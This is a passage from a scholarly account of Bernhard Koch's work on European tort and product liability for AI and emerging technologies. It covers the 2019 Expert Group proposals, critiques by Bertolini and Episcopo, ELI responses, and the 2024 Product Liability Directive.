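The robot's records may show what happened. The experts wanted producers to build in logging where this was proportionate, given the cost, the danger and other people's privacy. They thought it clearly worthwhile for autonomous cars but inadvisable for a talking doll, which would have to record a child's conversations. If the retailer refused to hand over the robot's records, or there were none, a court would presume that the missing data would have confirmed what the pedestrian was trying to prove, though the retailer could rebut this. If the retailer had to pay only because the manufacturer had left out the logging device, it could recover the money from the manufacturer.

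The cause may remain unclear even with complete records. The experts generally kept the burden of proving causation on the victim, out of fairness to both sides. A court could lighten that burden after weighing several factors, including the likelihood that the technology contributed to the harm, any known defect, how well anyone can reconstruct what happened inside the system, who can obtain and understand the data, and the seriousness of the injury. This weighing is in the spirit of Wilburg's flexible system.

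The robot example can be illustrated with invented figures. There is a 45% probability that the missed update caused the accident, a 30% probability that overloading did, and a 25% probability that the cause was the hacker, the teenagers or the roof tile. No single cause reaches 50%, so a court that required the pedestrian to prove one of them on the balance of probabilities would dismiss the claim. But the two causes within the retailer's sphere together account for 75%. Under the experts' approach, the retailer would have to prove that neither the missed update nor the overloading was to blame, and would pay for the whole injury if it could not. Under strict liability, it would not matter which of these two causes was responsible, but the pedestrian would still have to link the injury to the robot's operation.

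The robot may also depend on several companies. One firm might make the vehicle, another the navigation software and a third the cloud service, with the three cooperating under contract and marketing the robot together. If one of the three parts must have failed in a way that triggers liability, but the pedestrian cannot tell which, the experts would treat the firms as a "commercial and technological unit" and allow the pedestrian to claim the full amount from any of them. The experts feared that businesses might otherwise split a product into separate parts to obscure who was responsible. A telephone company that supplied only the mobile connection would normally stay outside the unit, because any other network would have done as well.

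Here the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies departed from the European Group, whose Principles would make each company liable only for a proportional share. The experts accepted in a footnote that proportional liability is fairer when one considers everyone involved. But the victim then has to collect from each company separately, and if one is insolvent, the victim loses that company's share. Companies that have chosen to work together can agree in advance how to divide the cost, which a pedestrian cannot do, so the departure seems justified for this group of defendants.

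Finally, the pedestrian might sue the car itself, an idea Koch dismissed in Gdańsk as "artificial and not intelligent". In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, possibly as "electronic persons". The experts replied that a robot can compensate nobody unless someone provides it with money or insurance. If the money runs out, victims will pursue the people behind the robot, and if there is always enough, the legal status makes no real difference. The experts described the attempt to reach those people as "piercing the electronic veil", a phrase they borrowed from Koch's 2019 chapter.

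### Objections from Bertolini and Episcopo

In a detailed critique published in 2021, the lawyers Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo welcomed much of the experts' account of existing law but thought the subject too broad for common rules. They argued that legislators should deal with each class of technology separately, as they had begun to do with drones and cars, because a trading program, a prosthetic hand and a driverless car differ in how they work, whom they endanger and whether anyone will insure them. The experts had also written that no single solution could suit every risk. They wanted legislators to treat comparable risks alike. That is compatible with separate statutes but leaves open how to decide which risks are comparable.

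Bertolini and Episcopo press this last point in discussing the line between strict and fault liability. They consider "significant harm" a circular criterion. A business could not know before an accident which kind of liability applied to it, and there is often too little data on new machines to estimate the danger. They also see no reason for strict liability to favour victims in public places, since a smart-home device can burn down a house and kill the guests in it. The experts had excluded such devices mainly because the devices do not move among the public, and had relied on contracts and workers' compensation to protect people near stationary machines. Guests usually have neither, so the objection is a good one, though product liability would still cover them if the device was defective. The uncertainty for businesses is easier to fix, because a statute could list the machines concerned.

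Bertolini and Episcopo also criticised the reliance on rules of evidence. "Disproportionate difficulties" is a vague condition, and a manufacturer could avoid the presumption about missing logs simply by handing over a mass of data that only an expensive engineer could interpret. Few people would hire one for a small claim. The experts had partly anticipated this problem, since they wanted the data in readable form and counted its intelligibility among the factors that bear on causation, but they were also reluctant to interfere with national procedure. Bertolini and Episcopo preferred to change substantive law. They suggested that it may be necessary to free victims from proving either the defect or its causal role and let the producer or operator contest both.

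In Gdańsk, Koch worried that reversing the burden of proof concealed a decision about who should bear the risk. They started from a similar observation but had the opposite worry, that piecemeal adjustments to the burden of proof avoided such a decision, which they thought was needed.

Bertolini and Episcopo's most practical objection concerns the number of defendants. The pedestrian hit by the robot might have claims against the retailer, a backend operator and the manufacturer, and might end up suing the weakest of them. They wanted one party to answer to the victim first and settle with the others later. The experts kept the claims side by side because they rest on different grounds, and left the defendants to divide the cost through recourse. For cars, the motor insurer already serves as the first point of contact in most cases, but without compulsory insurance for delivery robots, the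 pedestrian would face the problem the critics described. The experts thought such insurance suitable where harm was frequent or severe and the operator was unlikely to be able to pay, but warned that it could keep a new technology off the market if no insurer would cover it.

They were less convincing on legal personality. They compared a robot to a company. It would be registered, have minimum capital and perhaps insurance, and victims could sue it directly. But victims' compensation would come from the capital and insurance, and a statute could require the operator to provide both without making the robot a legal person.

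In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a later study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. He still calls for one defendant but now adopts a high-risk category, which he and Episcopo had viewed with suspicion in 2021.

### Comparing the law as it stood

In 2020 Koch published a 22-page article, "Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies: An Overview", in the *Journal of European Tort Law*. That spring the Commission requested a study of how existing tort law would deal with harm caused by artificial intelligence. Geistfeld, Karner and Koch completed the *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in November 2020. The Commission published it the following year, and it later appeared in a book (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch 2023). Karner and Koch wrote the European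 part, and Mark Geistfeld added a part on the United States because of the country's leading position in the technology. The Commission asked for key aspects of selected legal systems, not a full account of every member state, and excluded product liability.

Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues used a method familiar from the European Group, setting out the differences between national rules and then applying the rules to specific machines. On causation, they compared how certain a judge must be, when a court will make proof easier for the victim and what happens if the cause remains unknown. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had already described how widely the required standards of proof differ. Most continental systems traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, while common law courts require only a probability above 50%. A victim who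 shows a 60% probability that a software company caused the harm could therefore win in Dublin but lose in Vienna on the same evidence.

Karner and Koch distinguish legal systems that normally require the victim to prove fault, those that generally require the defendant to disprove it, and those that shift the burden only in particular situations. The expert group had noted that Hungary and Estonia are among the countries that generally presume fault. The burden of proof matters more with autonomous systems, because the victim may not know what a careful operator should have done with a machine that makes its own decisions.

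Strict liability varies even more. Some countries have only individual statutes for particular risks, some add a general clause on dangerous activities, and others, such as France, impose liability for things in general. Geistfeld and colleagues also examine whether courts may extend a statute by analogy, which defences the defendant has and how much the victim can recover. Analogy matters for machines that no legislator had in mind, and according to the expert group, only Austria allowed courts to extend individual strict liability statutes in this way.

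The three use cases are autonomous road vehicles, autonomous lawnmowers and combine harvesters, and drones. Many traffic laws were written for cars with drivers. The expert group had found that the Italian regime depended on a driver's involvement, that Malta relied on fault, and that Greek and Dutch strict liability did not protect passengers. The person behind the wheel of a driverless car is in effect a passenger, so rules that exclude passengers could leave that person without a claim.

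The second use case covers lawnmowers and harvesters, which do similar work on different scales. A lawnmower stays in the garden, but a harvester may count as a motor vehicle, so Karner and Koch examined at some length whether road traffic liability would apply to it. In countries with liability for things or a general clause on dangerous activities, a victim might have a strict liability claim even if road traffic liability did not apply.

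They found five possible positions on drones in national law. A country may have a special rule for drones, or it may apply its rules on aircraft, on means of transport or on dangerous activities in general. In some countries no special regime applies. A person hit by a falling drone might therefore have to prove the operator's fault to receive compensation in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

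## Product liability reform and new drafts of tort law, 2021 to 2026

In autumn 2021 the European Commission opened a consultation on adapting liability rules to digital technology and artificial intelligence. Koch led the working group that wrote the European Law Institute (ELI) response, due by 10 January 2022. He is named first among its seven authors, and the ELI's Council adopted the text, so it does not represent only his views.

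In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) want legislators to examine national liability law before they harmonise it. A new European claim helps mainly where victims now receive little. For example, victims in most member states hardly used the 1985 Product Liability Directive in its first decades because they already had other claims. Some victims can also rely on a contract or on social insurance, and countries differ in which losses they compensate.

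Koch and colleagues also ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to obtain compensation than someone hit by an ordinary car. The injuries are the same, so they expect legislators to justify any difference. They accept that there may be good reasons. Autonomous systems are opaque, depend on many suppliers and change after their sale, which makes mistakes harder to prove. But this matters only where national law requires the victim to prove a mistake. In Austria, where the keeper is strictly liable, a pedestrian has the same claim whichever car hits her. In a country that requires fault, such as Malta, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no driver to blame, so a special rule would only bring her level with other victims.

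Rules on artificial intelligence may matter more later, when whoever paid the victim tries to recover the money from the producer. Koch and colleagues also doubt that making claims easier will be enough to win public confidence, particularly in a technology that people expect to reduce accidents.

### The smart watch

Koch had argued since 2017 that software developers already counted as producers. The ELI response asks the EU to settle the point and to cover software acquired separately as well as software inside a device. Otherwise the same flaw could lead to liability if the program came installed on a machine but not if the user downloaded it. The response treats online subscription software the same way, because customers expect it to be just as safe. Artificial intelligence would be covered as a kind of software.

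The main example is a smart watch, which Koch and colleagues take from the preamble to the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods. The watch works only with another company's app, which the buyer downloads to a phone. Suppose the watch is meant to warn of an irregular heartbeat. It measures the pulse correctly, but the app misinterprets the signal and gives no warning, and the wearer collapses and breaks her arm. Under the 1985 Directive, the watch's manufacturer could argue that the watch had no defect when it was sold and that the problem arose later, from the other company's app.

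The response would treat the app as part of the watch, because the watch cannot perform its primary functions without it. The wearer could claim her whole loss from the watch manufacturer, which would then seek reimbursement from the app developer, usually under a contract between them. She would have to prove that the watch and app together were less safe than people may expect and that this caused her fall, but she would not have to prove which of them failed. She could also sue the developer directly. If the developer is insolvent, the manufacturer bears the loss, which seems fair because it chose to sell a watch that depends on another company's app and could have checked both the app and the company.

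By contrast, *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (European Law Institute, 2022) treats an optional app, such as a banking app that a smartphone owner installs, as a product in its own right. If the wearer of the watch added a sleep tracker from an unrelated firm, only that firm would be liable for the tracker's defects.

### Why the authors left out data

Koch and colleagues did not want product liability to cover data that a device receives regularly, such as maps for a navigation system. They pointed out that lawyers disagree about whether information can be a product, and that the recipient usually has a contract with the supplier. In June 2021, the Court of Justice had held that advice printed in a newspaper was not a product, even though the newspaper was. The case concerned an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to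 five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. Koch published a note on the judgment in 2022.

If a car hits a cyclist because its map is wrong, the argument from contract does little for her, since she has no contract with the map supplier. The response partly makes up for this by placing the burden of proof on the car's producer. To avoid liability, the producer would have to prove that outside data caused the accident and that nobody could reasonably expect the car to filter out or cope with the error. The producer would probably fail to prove this if the car had followed its map onto a collapsed bridge.

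### Artificial intelligence and the liability of animal keepers

Product liability would not cover every loss that artificial intelligence causes, so the response also considers what other rules might apply. Koch and colleagues reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous systems. They do not think that a high-risk classification under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a proposal, is enough alone, since that category also includes software for selecting job applicants, which may discriminate but does not cause physical injury.

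For other systems, they favour a middle course in some circumstances. The law would presume that the business responsible for the system had breached a duty of care, and the business could avoid liability by proving that it had done everything that could reasonably be expected at the time. The victim would not have to find a mistake in a system she cannot examine, and developers would have a reason to build in safeguards and keep records that explain what happened. The standard of care would also rise with technical progress.

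Many European countries already treat animal keepers this way. If a dog bites a visitor, the cause may be years of poor training that nobody can reduce to a single error, and the dog may behave unpredictably in any case. The law therefore presumes that the keeper was careless and lets him prove otherwise. In 2003, Koch placed domestic animals at a similar point on his continuum between fault and strict liability. The comparison works less well for a business that buys a finished system, because someone else trained it. For such users, the response also supports the 2019 expert group's proposal to hold a business liable for a machine's mistakes as it would be for an employee's.

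Koch and colleagues would use such presumptions only where the victim would otherwise face disproportionate difficulty or cost. They were more reluctant to reverse the burden of proving causation. If the cause is hard to establish, the defendant will struggle to disprove it as much as the victim would to prove it, so reversing the burden often decides the case. They would first try the 2019 expert group's rules on log files and missing data. For mass-produced goods, the producer's record of earlier claims might reveal a pattern of defects.

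Koch returned to the subject at a colloquium in Münster in November 2022. His lecture became the 2023 chapter "The Grey Zone Between Fault and Strict Liability – and Where to Place AI".

### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The same group met again in spring 2022, with Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti as its reporters, to develop a text by Christiane Wendehorst into a complete draft directive. The ELI's Council approved the draft in July as a "toolbox" for legislators. On 28 September the Commission published two proposals, one to replace the 1985 Directive and one for a separate AI Liability Directive. The second would have left the grounds of liability to national law but given victims better access to evidence and introduced presumptions about fault and causation.

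Koch was again a reporter for the European Law Institute's (2023) *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*, which commented on both texts. The ELI welcomed the first but repeated the objection about the self-driving car, questioning why only victims of artificial intelligence should have "an extremely complex set of provisions" when other technology could be just as opaque. It preferred a rule for all technologies that would require a business that breached its duties under product safety law to compensate the people those duties protect.

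The ELI's feedback illustrates the rule with a program that assesses applicants for credit. After some time on the market, the program turns out to reject an unusual number of creditworthy people. It also turns out that 30% of the bank employees supposed to supervise it do not understand its limitations and fail to step in. If the producer does nothing, it may have to compensate a creditworthy applicant for her financial loss, provided she can prove causation. Ordinary product liability would not help her, because she has suffered no injury or damage to property or data.

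The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. This suited opponents of separate rules for artificial intelligence, but the EU did not adopt the ELI's alternative either. The rejected applicant therefore still depends largely on national tort law, which in some countries rarely compensates purely financial loss.

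### What the 2024 Directive adopted

The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It expressly includes software, and Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, reads it as covering programs that run on the supplier's own computers as well as downloads. This matches the ELI proposals on a central point. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Wagner considers the exemption unnecessary, since better definitions would have excluded non-commercial suppliers anyway.

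Under the Directive, the wearer of the smart watch could now sue the app's developer, because the app is itself a product. She could also hold the watch manufacturer liable for the app, but only if the manufacturer had authorised its connection to the watch. The ELI response had focused mainly on whether the watch needed the app, while the Directive also makes the manufacturer's control decisive.

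The Directive goes further than the response on some kinds of data. It treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a car's navigation system as a "related service", so the carmaker may be liable for errors in the data if it controls the service. This is better for the cyclist, who would no longer lose her claim merely because the mistake was in the data and not in the car. The Directive still does not cover pure information, such as the horseradish advice, even in an e-book.

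Victims can also claim for the destruction or corruption of private data, as the ELI had proposed. Koch had written about damage to computer files in 2022. Wagner expects the change to have little practical effect, because an owner who has a copy loses nothing, and the loss of someone's only wedding photographs is usually emotional rather than financial.

Koch and colleagues had proposed that a manufacturer that keeps supplying software updates should be liable for a defect unless it shows that the defect was absent both at the original sale and at the latest update. The Directive reaches a similar result by holding the manufacturer liable for software defects that arise while the product is under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply an update that the product needed to remain safe, as the 2019 expert group had recommended.

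The burden of proof stays with the victim, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume the defect or the causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Law Institute supported these rules in substance but found the Commission's wording confusing. It argued that a likelihood of 51% should be enough, but that the draft also required "sufficiently relevant evidence", which courts in most countries would take to mean more than that. The final text omits that phrase.

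The ELI had less success with the development-risk defence for undiscoverable defects. It doubted that the defence was still needed and wanted at least a clearer account of what a manufacturer ought to know. In a 1997 case, an adviser to the Court of Justice had discussed the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. The ELI pointed out that the manufacturer could now find such a paper online and have it translated automatically. The Directive keeps the defence without explaining how far a manufacturer must search. However, it restores member states' right to exclude the defence, which the Commission had proposed to remove. They may keep existing exclusions and, under certain conditions, add new ones for particular kinds of product.

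The time limits for claims also changed. Koch and colleagues wanted to abolish the rule that ends all claims ten years after a product reaches the market, because some medicines cause illness much later. The Commission proposed 15 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The final Directive allows 25 years for these injuries and keeps the ten-year limit for other claims.

### Wagner on the new Directive

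Wagner regards the Directive as a complete overhaul of the old one, based on the coherent principle that liability should follow control. The driver of an ordinary car decides where it goes and how fast. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer has largely made these decisions through the software, so Wagner wants the manufacturer to bear the full cost of accidents and consider that cost when designing the car. He therefore thinks the Commission was right to reform manufacturers' liability instead of creating a new liability for users. He also saw little urgent need for the AI Liability Directive.

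Koch's 2019 proposal to keep the victim's claim with the motor insurer is closer to Wagner's position than it looks. The Directive allows someone who has taken over the victim's rights, such as an insurer that has paid her, to claim in her place, so the manufacturer can still bear the cost of a defect. Koch and Wagner differ over accidents in which nobody can show a defect. Koch's proposal leaves the cost of those accidents with the keeper's insurer, which gives the manufacturer less reason to make a car safer than people are entitled to expect. Wagner's principle would address this better, but the Directive does not go that far, because it still requires a defect.

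The Directive is weaker on reimbursement between businesses. The watch manufacturer that has compensated the wearer must rely on national law to recover from the app developer. The European Law Institute had warned that the manufacturer might lose to the victim under one set of evidence rules and then fail against the developer under another. It asked for minimum common rules on proof and time limits, which the Directive does not provide.

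Wagner is more critical of the continued focus on consumers. If a defective battery burns down a flat and the carpenter's workshop below, the flat's owner can claim for her property damage under the Directive, while the carpenter has to rely on national law. The ELI would also have preferred to end this distinction. Wagner notes that the Directive passed too quickly for much academic advice, and that industry hardly resisted it. He suspects that European trade associations saw little reason to defend manufacturers now mostly based in China and other non-EU countries.

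Koch and Wagner both spoke about the reform at the Annual Conference on European Tort Law in Vienna in April 2024. Koch's paper, "Product Liability on the Way to the Digital Age", appeared that August in the same issue of the *Journal of European Tort Law* as Wagner's. He also lectured on the subject in Innsbruck in April 2024 and published a German chapter under the same title, "Produkthaftung im digitalen Zeitalter", in 2025.

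### Austrian law

Austria and the other member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so Austrian courts will keep applying the old rules to earlier products for years. A late statute would still harm victims, because a directive does not by itself give them a claim against a private company. Courts must, however, interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

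Austria has little choice in its rules on defective products, because member states may not make them stricter or more lenient unless the Directive allows it. Austria can still decide when the keeper of a machine or the operator of a dangerous activity should be liable even without a defect. Koch considered liability law as a whole in an expert opinion for the Austrian Jurists' Conference, which met in Innsbruck in May 2025. The University of Innsbruck lists the opinion, *Zukunftsfähiges österreichisches Haftungsrecht* ("Austrian liability law fit for the future"), as his first monograph since his habilitation thesis of 1999. He had already spoken about liability in the digital age at the 2018 conference in Salzburg. An English article, "Tort Law Reform in Austria", also appeared in 2025.

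In 2005 a working group at the Austrian Ministry of Justice, which included Koziol, presented a draft with a general clause on strict liability for sources of high danger. Other scholars published a rival draft, and parliament enacted neither. In a 2010 essay, Koch compared the national drafts with the international ones. A general clause would change less in Austria than in Germany, because Austrian courts already extend strict liability statutes to comparable dangers. It could still help operators of delivery robots or new kinds of drones, who may not know until after an accident whether a court will extend strict liability to them.

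### Revising the Principles

The European Group on Tort Law is also revising its Principles of 2005, and Koch says he leads the work. He lectured on it in Nijmegen in November 2022 and published a chapter, "Re-Drafting the Principles of European Tort Law", the following year. The members agreed that strict liability was the most urgent subject and began drafting new provisions on it in 2023. Koch can now argue again for something like the broad clause he and Koziol proposed in 2000, but the English position on road accidents, which helped to narrow that clause, has not changed.

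Koziol opened the 2026 Annual Conference on European Tort Law in Vienna with a lecture on rethinking the law of loss allocation. Koch spoke two days later, on 10 April. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' programme gives the title of his lecture as "Developments in Tort Law in Europe 2025 – Comparative Remarks", while his own list has "25 Years of Tort Law in Europe". A session on the harmonisation of tort law followed.

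Koch still holds his chair in Innsbruck. He has directed the university's course in medical law since 2013 and has been the law faculty's dean of studies since 2021. He has been a visiting professor at the Université Jean Moulin Lyon 3 since 2022.
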